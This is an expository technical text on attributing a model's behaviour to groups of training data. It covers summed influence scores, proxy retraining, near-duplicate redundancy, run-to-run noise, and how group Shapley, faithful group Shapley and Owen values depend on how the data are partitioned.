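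For deep networks, researchers also disagree about what to compare the estimates with. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a study of when summed influence hides differences within a group, uses reference models that stay close to the trained one. Heo and colleagues retrain from scratch, which is the right comparison for learning what the model would have been like without the data.

### Retraining small proxy models

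A proxy, a much smaller model of the same kind, can make group removal practical by reducing the compute it takes. An engineer trains the proxy once on all the data and once without each group, then assumes that removing a group would affect the large model in the same way.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested that assumption on language models. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets. Six datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers, and the other four were built with methods that select useful text. They then checked whether datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave a low loss to the largest model, which had 760 million parameters.

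The proxy models' losses mostly tracked the large model's. A proxy with 57 million parameters used 175 times less computing, yet its losses explained 99% of the variation in the large model's losses on two of the six test sets, 97% on two more and 89% on another, but only 65% on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension set. Agreement on individual SQuAD questions was also weaker than on individual items from other tests, so proxies are safer for predicting average performance than performance on a single question. A smaller proxy, using 370 times less computing, did poorly on SQuAD and on a set of trivia questions. A proxy can still be useful without being good at a task, since on two tests, proxies no more accurate than random guessing tracked the large model's loss closely.

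If each training run used 1/175 of the computing of one large run, removing each of the Common Pile's 30 sources in turn would take 31 runs, including one with all the sources, and about 18% of the large run's computing. Running each one five times would take about 89%.

Small proxies save compute, but it is uncertain how well they predict the effect of removing one source from a large model's training data. Khaddaj and colleagues compared models trained on entirely different datasets. Removing one source out of 30 is a much smaller change, and the noise between runs could hide its effect. Their largest model was also less than a tenth the size of the Llama model that Heo and colleagues used. The proxies trained on less text too, with the 57-million-parameter model seeing about a thirteenth as much. If the proxy's text is a random sample, a website with 100 pages in the large run would have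 about eight in the small one. Proxies are therefore better suited to datasets and large websites than to small ones.

Khaddaj and colleagues also used proxies to calculate example scores. On an image task, TRAK scores from networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest network predicted its behaviour almost as well as its own scores did, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.19 rather than 0.21. But even 0.21 is low, so proxies save computation without making the summed scores reliable.

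### When summing is safe, and what to retrain

For a linear model with a reasonable penalty on large weights, Koh and colleagues' results support using sums to rank groups of up to about a quarter of the data, even when their members are alike. Dividing each sum by 1 − f before ranking takes almost no extra computation and removes the error in the mean example. For deep networks, sums are reasonable for small groups whose members resemble one another no more than random examples do. Most websites, classes and clusters don't meet that condition, so their sums are useful only for making a shortlist. No sum should be read as the amount by which the target would change.

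A modest set of retraining runs, on a proxy if necessary, can show whether the ranking holds:

- Train on the full data several times with different random seeds, to learn how much the target varies by chance.
- Remove the top-ranked group and its closest rival, since a decision usually depends on their order.
- Remove the largest group, because its sum is likely to be the most understated.
- Remove a group full of near-copies even if its sum is small, since a low sum can hide a large joint effect.
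- Remove a random group as large as the top-ranked one, to separate the effect of losing that particular text from the effect of losing that much text.

All the runs should use the same number of training steps, or the effect of a shorter run will look like the effect of missing data. If the removal effects and the sums rank the groups more similarly than chance would explain, the sums are probably good enough to rank the remaining groups. If they don't, the engineer should retrain without each group that could change the decision, one at a time.

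## Why removing one of several similar examples can show no effect

If retraining a model without one document produces no visible change, the document may have been useless, but there are two other common explanations. Other documents may contain the same information, so the model loses nothing without one of them. Or the document may have a real effect that is smaller than the variation between training runs. Detecting the effect requires removing more data at once in the first case and training more models in the second.

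### A fact that appears in k copies

Suppose k pages state the same fact, and a model answers a question about it correctly exactly when at least one of them is in its training data. Let the utility function V be 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. If k is 2 or more, removing one page leaves V at 1, so every page has a leave-one-out effect of 0. Removing any k − 1 of the pages also leaves V at 1, but removing all k lowers it to 0.

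An example's Shapley value is the average change in V from adding it, over random orderings of the training examples. V rises from 0 to 1 when the first of the k pages is added, and the later copies change nothing. Each page is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/k, and the k values add up to the effect of removing all the copies.

Methods that train on random subsets give another answer. If a subset contains each example with probability p, a page matters only when the subset has none of the other k − 1 copies. Its score is therefore

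$$(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The Shapley value is the average of this expression over all p from 0 to 1.

| Copies | Leave-one-out effect of each | Shapley value of each | Score from random halves | Score from random 70% subsets | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 1 |

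With ten copies, only the Shapley value is still large enough to notice. But a value of 0.1 could belong to one of ten copies of an essential fact or to the only source of a minor one, and the number alone doesn't reveal which. (Sharing the credit this way also lets an owner gain by posting extra copies, which matters when scores set payments.)

Real models often need to see a fact more than once to learn it. Suppose a model needs three copies, and scores 1 if it learns the fact and 0 if it doesn't. If the data contain exactly three copies, removing any one lowers the score by 1, so the three leave-one-out effects add up to 3 even though the total score is only 1. If someone adds a fourth copy, every leave-one-out effect drops to 0, while each copy's Shapley value falls only from 1/3 to 1/4.

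### Unique and shared information

*Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) divides what an example contributes into unique information, meaning patterns that no other example captures, and information it shares with other examples. Deleting the example removes only the unique information, because the other examples still supply the rest. In the k-copies case, all the information is shared.

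Removing one of several similar examples can leave a model's predictions unchanged, as a curve fitted to a set of points shows. One training point, A, lies close to a test point, B, and the curve passes exactly through A. Refitting without A gives the same curve, because A's neighbours are enough to determine it, so A's leave-one-out influence on B is zero. The influence function also gives zero, because for squared error its score is proportional to the gap between an example's label and the model's prediction, and A has no gap. Zero is the right answer for deciding whether to delete A, but a poor guide to which data support the prediction at B.

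Their remedy is to change labels instead of deleting examples. They first train the finished model a little further to make it worse on the test case, with a penalty that keeps it close to the training data. They then run this altered model on every training input and use its predictions as new labels. The result is a baseline dataset with the same inputs but less information about the test case. Finally, they move all the labels from the baseline back to their true values in small steps, and at each step they estimate how much each example's change of label alters the loss on the test case. An example's score is the total over the path:

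$$I(i) = -\int_0^1 \nabla T(\theta_t)^{\top} H_t^{-1} J_i(t)\,(y_i - \bar{y}_i)\,dt.$$

Here ȳ_i is the baseline label, y_i is the true label, and θ_t and H_t are the parameters and the Hessian at point t on the path. J_i(t) measures how fast the gradient on example i changes with its label. The scores add up to the change in test loss from the baseline to the real data, so a negative score means the example helped. With squared error, the ordinary influence function is the special case that takes a single step from a baseline in which every label equals the trained model's prediction.

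All the labels change together, so no copy keeps the old information while another loses it. Exact copies have the same baseline label and follow the same path, so they get equal scores, much as they do with the Shapley value.

The evidence for the method is still limited. Yang and colleagues tested it with the linear datamodeling score. On a linear regression with 100 training examples, it scored 0.859 and influence functions scored 0.856 when the training labels had little noise. With noisy training labels and cleaner test labels, it scored 0.768 and influence functions scored 0.423. On 5,000 handwritten digits, it scored 0.16 and the next best method, TracIn, scored 0.14. The linear datamodeling score relies on random subsets, which rarely leave out a whole group of similar examples, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the method handles redundancy, the problem it was meant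 to solve.

### Memorization and rare subpopulations

Leave-one-out effects are largest for examples that have no substitutes. The best-known evidence comes from *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020), which tested a theory Feldman had proposed a year earlier. According to the theory, natural data contain many rare subpopulations, such as an unusual view of a common object, and a model can only get these right by memorizing the few training examples that represent them. The model can't distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, so it memorizes both.

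They define the memorization of example i as its leave-one-out effect on itself:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{model trained with } i \text{ labels it correctly}] - \Pr[\text{model trained without } i \text{ does}].$$

Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Instead, they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained another 4,000 each on MNIST and on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Each network used a random 70% of its dataset. For every image, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't.

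About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for the same number of random images. Feldman and Zhang think most of the random images were easy ones that added nothing, although a random set would also include about a third of the memorized images.

ImageNet had 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 0.15. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image. On CIFAR-100, removing all the training images in such pairs cut overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

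The finding that single images can matter this much is convincing, but the method is biased towards finding such images. With 70% subsets, an image with one interchangeable copy in the training set can score at most about 0.3, and an image with two copies at most about 0.09, which is below the cut-off. A test image that depends on three interchangeable photographs would therefore not be counted.

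A near-duplicate in the training set lowers a training image's measured influence, but a near-duplicate in the test set raises it. In almost every pair with influence above 0.4, the training and test images were near-duplicates or belonged to the same series of photographs.

Datamodels later used the same random-subset design on a larger scale, and TRAK then needed far fewer models. Feldman and Zhang also tried the shortcut of retraining only the network's last layer, but it failed, finding 38 memorized images in CIFAR-100 compared with 18,099 with full training.

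The version of their score that uses random halves averages over uniformly random subsets, which gives the Banzhaf value. They describe this version as closely related to the Shapley value, but the two values differ widely for redundant data. For each of ten copies, the Banzhaf value is 0.002 and the Shapley value is 0.1.

### Effects smaller than the variation between runs

Noise can hide an effect even when an example has no substitutes. Suppose the target varies between identical training runs with a standard deviation σ, and removing a document changes its average by δ. If an engineer trains R models with the document and R without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/R). For δ to be twice that error, the engineer needs

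$$R = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If σ is 0.02, two runs on each side are enough to detect the encyclopedia page's effect of 0.05 in the bridge example. Detecting an effect of 0.002 would take 800 runs on each side. If an example's effect shrinks in proportion to the size of the training set and the noise stays the same, detecting it with ten times as much data takes 100 times as many runs.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that noise explains many reported failures of leave-one-out tests. They trained small networks to predict the strength of concrete from eight measurements, removed single examples, and compared the real changes with predictions made by differentiating through the training run. The correlation between individual predicted and real outcomes was close to 0. But averaging over many random seeds revealed small shifts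 in the mean, and with hundreds of seeds for each removal, the correlation between predicted and real means approached 90%. They kept the number of training steps the same however much data they removed, and they chose the seeds for the full and reduced datasets independently.

Measuring only the change in the average prediction can also miss an example's effect. In a simple regression, removing one example changed the average most, but removing a different one changed the whole distribution of predictions most. Removing the second example moved the average only modestly but made the models' predictions differ much more from one another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked random subsets of the concrete data by how much removing them changed the average and by how much it changed the variance. Only 8% of the top tenth was the same in both rankings. An engineer who records only averages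 could therefore report no effect for data that make the model's behaviour more consistent.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test on a language model in *LoRIF*, which introduces a way to compress stored gradients so that influence scores work on larger models. They took 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text and chose 50 of them at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs. To reduce noise, every run with the same seed started from the same parameters and used the same batches, except that the batch with the removed sequence shrank from eight sequences to seven.

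For each of 487 test passages, the 50 removals were ranked by their change in loss, averaged over the seeds. The average rank correlation with the predicted effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method that also compresses gradients. Correlations well above 0 for randomly chosen sequences mean that gradients can partly predict the effects of single removals. The correlations don't show how many of the individual effects were large enough to distinguish from 0, and some of the gap between 0.4 and 1 may be noise that remained after 50 runs. Each sequence was about a thousandth of the data, a far larger share than any page has in a real pretraining corpus.

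Noise also makes near-identical examples look different. *SCARV* (2026), a study of how to rank text examples consistently, found that on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, rankings based on each example's loss had a rank correlation of only 0.33 between seeds. Taking the median over five seeds raised it to 0.63. Also pooling scores within groups of similar examples raised it only to 0.64, and on film-review sentences with artificial near-duplicates, pooling made agreement slightly worse than the median alone. Pooling can't fix redundancy either, because if every example in a group scores zero, the group's average is zero too.

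An engineer can tell noise from redundancy by doing more runs. If the average effect of removing one page settles at a value away from 0, noise was hiding the effect. If the average stays near 0 while its margin of error shrinks, but removing the page together with its near-copies changes the target, the cause is redundancy. Both causes can apply at once, since a few partial substitutes may shrink an effect until noise hides it.

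### Merging near-duplicates into one unit

The test for redundancy is to treat all the copies as one attribution unit and remove it:

1. **Find the near-duplicates.** Hashing, which turns each text into a short code, finds exact copies. For near-copies, *SEDD* (2025), a tool for removing duplicates from large datasets, describes MinHash as a standard method. It reduces each document to a small set of numbers computed from its word sequences, and the share of numbers two documents have in common estimates how much text they share.
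2. **Merge them.** Link every pair whose similarity exceeds a chosen cut-off, and treat each linked group as one unit. Documents with no near-copy stay as units of their own, so the result is still a partition of the training set.
3. **Remove the merged unit.** Retrain without all its members, using several seeds and the same number of training steps as the full run.
4. **Remove a random set of equal size.** Match the number of tokens as well as the number of documents if lengths differ, and use the same seeds.

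Parts of documents are also copied. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that developers look for duplicate documents, paragraphs or sentences. A search that compares only whole documents would miss a paragraph quoted on many otherwise different pages, and removing one of those pages would again show no effect.

Li and colleagues removed up to a quarter of a larger training set without matching the number of training steps, so, as they point out, their comparisons with the full model also include the effect of shorter training.

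*Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) compared removing duplicates with removing random examples from the training data of Pearl, a model that scores image captions. After three passes through the data, Pearl's agreement with human judgements on duplicated test samples was 36.6 with the full training set, 36.2 after random removal and 28.9 after removal of the duplicates. Random removal made almost no difference on the other test samples either, so the size of the training set can't explain the drop.

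The result also depends on whether the engineer removes all the copies or keeps one. *Different Defects, Different Effects* (2026), an audit of face-recognition data, keeps one image from each group of duplicates and compares the result with removing random images. This tests whether the extra copies helped, and in the k-copies case it would show that they didn't. Removing the whole group tests whether the content helped, and it would show that it did. An engineer who wants to save computing needs the first test, and one who wants to know where the model learned a fact needs the second.

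Removing duplicates before training makes later attribution easier, because the remaining copy accounts for the whole group's effect. It doesn't explain a model already trained with the duplicates, because retraining without them produces a different model. Some developers keep the duplicates but show them to the model less often, as *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes, and those copies still need to be merged for attribution.

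### How the similarity cut-off changes the result

Suppose twelve pages carry the same press release, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn a fact. Eight are nearly identical, and four are edited versions that share about 85% of their text with every other page. If pages must share at least 90% of their text to be grouped together, the eight form one unit, and removing it shows no effect because the four edited pages remain. If the cut-off is 80%, all twelve form one unit, and removing it has an effect of 1 because no copy remains. Kandpal and colleagues used both cut-offs in building the Common Pile, so the difference is well within normal practice.

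As long as more data never hurts, lowering the cut-off can raise but not reduce the effect of removing the unit that contains a given page, because the unit can only grow. However, a low cut-off also merges pages with the same layout but different facts. For example, two entries in a directory of bridges may differ only in the name and the year. If the engineer merges the whole directory into one unit, removing it may have a large effect, but the engineer won't know which entry mattered.

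Linking pairs can also join documents that are less similar than the cut-off requires. If A and B share 85% of their text, B and C share 85%, and A and C share 70%, a cut-off of 80% puts all three in one unit. Requiring every pair to pass would separate A from C, but the choice of which one to group with B would be arbitrary. It is safest to repeat the removal at two or three cut-offs and report the cut-off with each effect. If the conclusion changes with the cut-off, it depends on how the engineer divided the data.

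Searching for shared wording misses pages that state the same fact in different words, whatever the cut-off. A rewritten page may have no long run of words in common with the original, and a translation will have none. Comparing embeddings finds some of these pages. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method that counts examples as duplicates when their embeddings lie within a set distance of each other. But a distance large enough to include every rewording of the bridge's opening date may also include pages about the bridge that never mention the date.

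For a single question, searching for the answer works better than searching for similar text. If removing the merged unit has no effect, the engineer can search the remaining data for the bridge's name near the year, read the results, add the pages that state the date to the group, and retrain. The resulting group fits only that question. The same page may belong to another group for a different fact, so these groups overlap and can't form a partition. Reworded copies that remain after a removal are also a problem when trying to make a model forget something.

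Even this search can miss a page that only implies the answer, such as a 1982 article about the bridge's fiftieth anniversary. If the model can work out from that article that the bridge opened in 1932, removing the pages that state the date will have no effect, even if the model originally learned the date from them.

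## How splitting and merging groups changes a source's score

In the press-release example, moving the similarity cut-off from 90% to 80% changed a unit's measured effect from 0 to 1, although the pages stayed the same. This can happen with any unit whose boundaries someone chooses. A partition artifact is a difference in apparent importance that comes from how the data are divided rather than what they contain. Readers can't spot one from the final ranking alone, because it shows only one way of dividing the data.

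### Large sources lead by total

Suppose an engineer has an influence score for every document, where a positive score means the document helps the model, and adds up the scores by website.

| Unit | Documents | Score per document | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site X | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 |
| Site Y | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Any one of ten equal sections of X | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

X has the higher total score, and Y has the higher score per document. If the engineer lists X as ten sections, Y also leads by total score, even though X's text, its scores and the model haven't changed.

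The total is the better guide to what the model would lose without the whole site, as far as summed scores can predict that. The score per document is more useful for choosing where to get 50 more documents, provided the new ones resemble the old. It is a mistake to use one score for the other purpose, for example by taking X's total as a sign that its writing is unusually useful.

Rankings by average score depend on whether the average is per document or per token. If X's documents average 200 tokens and Y's average 8,000, X scores 0.005 per thousand tokens and Y only 0.0025, so X leads again. Small sites also get extreme averages by chance. The average over 10 documents varies ten times as much as the average over 1,000, so tiny sites will fill both the top and the bottom of a per-document ranking even if all sites are equally good. Most sites in a web corpus are tiny, so this affects most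 of the ranking.

### Helpful and harmful documents cancel

Suppose a forum has 200 documents, of which 100 score +0.003 and 100 score −0.003. Its total is 0, the same as for a site whose 200 documents all score 0. For someone deciding whether to drop the whole forum, 0 is a reasonable answer. For someone cleaning the data it is misleading. If the helpful documents are in the forum's advice section and the harmful ones are on its joke board, listing the two separately gives +0.3 and −0.3, and the engineer can keep one and drop the other. (This is simple arithmetic. In the cancellation that Hu and colleagues studied, removing one example changes the effect of another.)

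Splitting the forum at random would hide the problem, because each half would total close to 0. The split has to follow something related to the difference, such as section, author or date.

Reporting separate totals for the positive and negative scores reveals the cancellation without splitting the group, but noise can produce the same pattern. If the forum's true scores were all 0 and the estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.003, the positive scores would still add up to about 0.24 and the negative ones to about −0.24. Scoring the documents again with a model trained from a different seed helps distinguish real cancellation from noise, because real differences should recur in the same documents.

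Scores can also cancel across test questions. A collection of Portuguese text may help on Portuguese questions and hurt on programming questions, and a target averaged over both would show no effect.

### The group Shapley value depends on how others divide their data

When scores are sums over documents, X's total stays at 1.0 however the engineer divides Y. The group Shapley value, which is the Shapley value computed with each group as a single player, lacks this property. For m groups and a utility function V,

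$$\mathrm{GSV}(G_k) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{I \subseteq \{1,\dots,m\} \setminus \{k\}} \binom{m-1}{|I|}^{-1} \big[ V(G_I \cup G_k) - V(G_I) \big],$$

where G_I is all the data in the groups listed in I. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) applies the same construction to groups of a model's input features. One attraction is that it needs far fewer training runs than scoring individual examples, because 30 sources have about a billion subsets while 30 million documents have unimaginably many.

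Suppose a model's performance is 0, 8, 12, 14 or 15 points after training on 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 identical examples. Anna and Ben each own two of the examples. The pair added first raises performance by 12 points and the other pair raises it by 3, so each owner has a group Shapley value of 7.5.

Now Ben registers his two examples under two company names. Anna is equally likely to come first, adding 12 points, between the two companies, adding 6 (from 8 to 14), or last, adding 3. Her value falls to the average, 7. Ben's companies get 4 each, or 8 together.

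Ben gains because Anna comes between his two companies in some orders. In those orders, one company adds the first 8 points and the other adds the last point, for a total of 9. With a single company, Ben would add either 12 or 3 points, an average of 7.5.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, call this a shell company attack and prove a condition under which it pays. Let V̄(s) be the average performance after training on s examples drawn at random from one distribution. Splitting a group in two raises its expected total if, for every s,

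$$\bar V(s+3) - 3\bar V(s+2) + 3\bar V(s+1) - \bar V(s) > 0.$$

For a learning curve that flattens out, this means the gain from each extra example falls by less each time. In the example, the gains are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so they fall by 4, then 2, then 1.

Diminishing returns alone do not guarantee that splitting raises a source's score. If the successive gains are 4, 3, 2 and 1, they fall by the same amount each time, and Ben gets 5 of the 10 points whether he splits or not. Splitting can also lower a source's score. Suppose the model learns a fact only once it has seen three copies, and Anna and Ben own two copies each. Each has a value of 0.5. If Ben splits, Anna supplies the third copy whenever she comes second or last, so her value rises to 0.67 and Ben's combined value falls to 0.33.

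Lee and colleagues argue that their condition fits machine learning because performance usually levels off with more data of the same kind. Their proof assumes that everyone's examples come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover cases where one owner has medical journals and another has song lyrics. They illustrated the attack with 200 simulated training points in two equal groups, and the first group's value fell as they split the second into two, three and four parts. A test that divided royalties between brand logos also showed the effect.

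### The faithful group Shapley value

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to require that a group's value stay the same however anyone divides the rest of the data. They call this faithfulness and combine it with group versions of the four axioms that define the ordinary Shapley value:

- Null player: a group gets 0 if adding any part of it to any training set never changes the model's performance.
- Symmetry: two groups of the same size get the same value if their members can be paired so that swapping partners never changes performance.
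- Linearity: if the utility is a weighted sum of two others, such as accuracy on two tests, then each group's value is the same weighted sum of its values on those tests.
- Efficiency: the values of all the groups add up to the performance of the model trained on everything, taking performance without data as 0.
- Faithfulness: a group that appears in two partitions has the same value in both.

They prove that only one method satisfies all five axioms: adding up the Shapley values of the group's individual examples. This sum is called the faithful group Shapley value. The proof starts with every example as its own group, where the first four axioms force each one to have its ordinary Shapley value. If one group G is then kept whole and every other example stays on its own, the other examples keep their values by faithfulness. By efficiency, G gets what remains, which is the sum of its members'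 values. Faithfulness then gives G the same value in every other partition that contains it.

The table compares three ways of scoring Anna and Ben.

| Score | Anna, before Ben splits | Ben, before he splits | Anna, after Ben splits | Ben's two companies together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost if the group is removed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Group Shapley value | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 8 |
| Faithful group Shapley value | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

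The group removal effect also satisfies the faithfulness axiom, since Anna's 3 points don't depend on what Ben does. It fails efficiency, because the two owners' effects add up to only 6 of the 15 points. Splitting even makes Ben look less important under this score.

Under the faithful value, splitting a group doesn't change its owner's total, but it can change the owner's place in a ranked list. After the split, Ben appears as two entries of 3.75, both below Anna's 7.5. The size artifact remains in the list, so a reader has to add up each owner's entries.

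Computing the faithful value takes many training runs. Estimating each example's value separately and adding the results would also add up the errors, so Lee and colleagues estimate the group's total directly. If a group G holds a share α of the n examples, then for all but small training sets they rely on an approximation that amounts to

$$\mathrm{FGSV}(G) \approx \alpha \big[ V(D) - V(\varnothing) \big] + \alpha(1-\alpha) \sum_{s=1}^{n-1} \Delta_s.$$

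The first term gives the group a share of the performance proportional to its size, and the second adjusts that share up or down. To measure Δ_s, they draw random training sets of s examples in which G has its usual share, and compare the effect of adding one more example from G with that of adding one from outside G. Ben's examples are identical to Anna's, so every Δ_s is 0 and he gets exactly half of the 15 points. The approximation is poor for small training sets, so for those they estimate the exact formula by sampling instead.

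Even so, the number of training runs grows slightly faster than the number of examples, which makes the method impractical for a corpus of billions of documents. The definition also depends on the performance of models trained on only a few examples, and a language model trained on ten documents is useless. Lee and colleagues suggest padding small training sets to a minimum size with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels.

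### Seven ways to group the same patients

Lee and colleagues compared the two values on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients. They used ten features of each patient, such as sex, age and body mass index, to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later. They trained ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, on 350 patients and measured its error on the other 92.

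They grouped the training patients in seven ways: by sex, age, body mass index and every combination of the three. Age and body mass index each had three bands, so a grouping had between 2 and 18 groups. To compare groupings, they added up the values of all the groups in a category. For example, when they grouped patients by both sex and age, the value of young patients was the sum of the values of young male and young female patients.

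Four of the seven groupings use age. Under the group Shapley value, the young, middle and old bands each ranked first in at least one of these four, while under the faithful value the young band ranked first in all of them. A hospital that used group Shapley values to decide which patients to recruit could therefore justify recruiting from any of the three age bands by picking a grouping that ranks that band first.

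The faithful values are consistent by definition, because a band's value is the same sum over the same patients in every grouping. Only the sampling error in the estimate varies. The experiment is therefore better evidence that group Shapley values are unstable on real data than that young patients are the most informative. All the results also come from one division into training and test patients, and a different 92 test patients might give another band the highest value.

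### When the owner is the right player

The faithful value averages over every possible training set, including those with only half of a publisher's articles. If the publisher licenses all its articles or none, no developer will train on such a set, and the group Shapley value averages only over training sets that could exist. *Computing a Data Dividend* (Bax, 2019), which proposes paying people a share of the profits from their data, likewise assumes that people who contribute several examples may include or withhold them all together.

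The group Shapley value and the faithful value can give very different answers. Bax uses the example of a jigsaw puzzle that is worth nothing until it is complete. Suppose it has ten pieces and is worth 1 when finished, and Anna holds nine pieces and Ben holds one. The group Shapley value is 0.5 each, because either of them can make the puzzle worthless by withholding their pieces. The faithful value is 0.9 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben, because every piece is equally necessary. The first split reflects bargaining power, and the second reflects how much each person contributed. Which split is fair can't be settled mathematically, because it depends on what the payment is for.

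The argument for treating the owner as the player depends on each player making an independent decision. If Anna registers nine companies with one piece each, her total group Shapley value rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but she still makes one decision for all nine. Anyone who bases payments on group Shapley values therefore needs to know who controls each group, which is hard when owners can use false identities. The argument is weak when a group has no owner. For example, nobody decides whether all young diabetes patients take part in a study, so the faithful value is the better choice there.

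### The Owen value

The Owen value, named after the game theorist who proposed it in 1977, keeps the all-or-nothing decisions between groups but also gives each example a score. Put the groups in a random order, then put the members of each group in a random order. An example's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over these orders:

$$\mathrm{Owen}(i) = \mathbb{E} \big[ V(B \cup P \cup \{i\}) - V(B \cup P) \big],$$

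where B is all the data in the groups that come before i's group, and P is the set of members of i's own group that come before i. Put another way, as in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), it is the Shapley value restricted to orders in which the members of each group follow one another.

In the puzzle, Ben's single piece has an Owen value of 0.5, and each of Anna's nine pieces has one of about 0.056. The ordinary Shapley value of every piece is 0.1. *Dimensions of Power* (2026) points out that the two values are equal when all players are in one group or each player is in a separate group.

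*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the Owen value in two steps. Each group first receives its Shapley value as if it were one player, then divides that value among its members. The members' total therefore equals the group's Shapley value, so a source gains as much by splitting a group as it does under group Shapley values. Ben's two examples have Owen values of 3.75 each when he has one company and 4 each after he splits it.

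The Owen value suits a newspaper that negotiates as a whole and then divides the payment among its journalists, but it does not protect against an owner who splits into several groups. An extension called the Winter value handles groups that contain other groups, as when a media company owns several newspapers. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* found in 2022 that researchers in the field had not yet used it. Bax shows how to compute exact Owen values efficiently, but only for simple models that count labels or take a vote among the most similar examples.

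### Cutting up the examples themselves

The faithful value takes the list of examples as given. If an owner changes the examples, their total can change too.

The curve V(s) = 16(1 − 2⁻ˢ) passes through the five values in Anna and Ben's example and also covers fractions of a document. Suppose performance depends only on the total amount of text, and Ben cuts each of his two documents in half. The training text is unchanged, but it now forms six examples instead of four. Anna's faithful value falls from 7.5 to about 7.2, and Ben's rises to about 7.8. However finely he cuts his documents, his total stays below 8.03. As with splitting a company, Ben gains because a smaller piece can be added early, when gains are largest, without the rest of its document.

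Corpus builders routinely split sources into smaller pieces. The Common Pile, for example, divides PressBooks books much more finely than Project Gutenberg books, which may account for part of any difference between the two collections' faithful values. One precaution is to cut every source into pieces with the same number of tokens before computing the values. The values still depend on the length chosen, but no single owner can change that length.

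Copying a document also changes the list of examples. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, but they leave open how to prevent gains from both copying and splitting for every utility function.

### The same problem in geography

Geographers have studied a similar difficulty since the 1930s. They call it the modifiable areal unit problem, meaning that statistics about places depend on where the boundaries are drawn. According to UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, an entry in a university consortium's guide to geographic information science, divisions can differ in scale, when small areas nest within larger ones, or in zoning, when there are equally many areas with different boundaries. Moving from pages to websites changes the scale. Regrouping the same documents by topic instead of by website, with the same number of units, changes the zoning.

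Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, reports that the share of Washington, D.C. residents who were not white was 69% for the whole city, 72% when calculated from census tracts and 56% when calculated from zip code areas. The figures probably differ because each area counts equally, however few people live there, much as a ranking of websites may give a ten-page site the same weight as a huge one. The share of elderly residents changed much less, from 12.2% for the city to 12.0% for tracts and 13.1% for the smaller block groups. Some results therefore change little when the boundaries change, but the only way to find out which ones is to recalculate them with different boundaries.

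Predicting which results will survive regrouping is hard. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) cites geographers who found that statistical results change "in wildly unpredictable ways" from one map to another.

The problem is worse for training data than for maps, for two reasons. Areas on a map are usually connected, which limits how anyone can draw them, but an engineer can put any two documents in the same group. Also, splitting one source's data can change another source's group Shapley value, whereas redrawing the border between two districts doesn't change the figures for a third.

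### Checks for a reader of a ranking

A reader can test a ranking of sources, without knowing the model in detail, by splitting or merging groups and recomputing the scores. If the scores are sums over documents, this takes only arithmetic. For removal effects or group Shapley values, most of these checks need new training runs, so it makes sense to check only the sources that a decision depends on.

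1. **Compare totals with scores per token.** If a source ranks high on both, its size doesn't explain its place. If it ranks high only by total, it may simply be large. If it ranks high only per token, check that it has enough text for the average to be reliable. Ask for the positive and negative totals too, in case they cancel.
2. **Split the leader.** Divide it into equal parts and find how many it takes before each part falls behind the runner-up. Site X ties with Y at five parts and falls behind at six. A source that stays ahead after a split into 50 has a much safer lead. Then divide it along lines that mean something, such as sections or authors, to look for parts that cancel.
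3. **Merge what belongs together.** Combine sources with the same owner, and combine near-duplicates. Merging the Stack Exchange sites in the DCLM corpus, for example, could move the network above English Wikipedia in a ranking by total.
4. **Change only the other groups.** Leave one source alone, split or merge the rest, and compute its score again. If the score changes, as Anna's did, it depends partly on how other people's data is divided, and the ranking should state which partition it used.
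5. **Compare each source with random groups of equal size.** Draw many random sets of documents with the same number of tokens as the source, score each set, and see where the source falls among them.

Comparing each source's total with that of a random set of the same number of documents can overturn a ranking. Suppose X has 1,000 documents with a total score of 1.0, and Y has 10 documents with a total score of 0.2, so X ranks first. Suppose also that all these documents are the same length, and that document scores across the corpus average 0.0012 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A random set of 1,000 documents would then total about 1.2, give or take 0.3, so X scores no better than random text. Ten random documents would total about 0.01, give or take 0.03, so Y scores far above chance.

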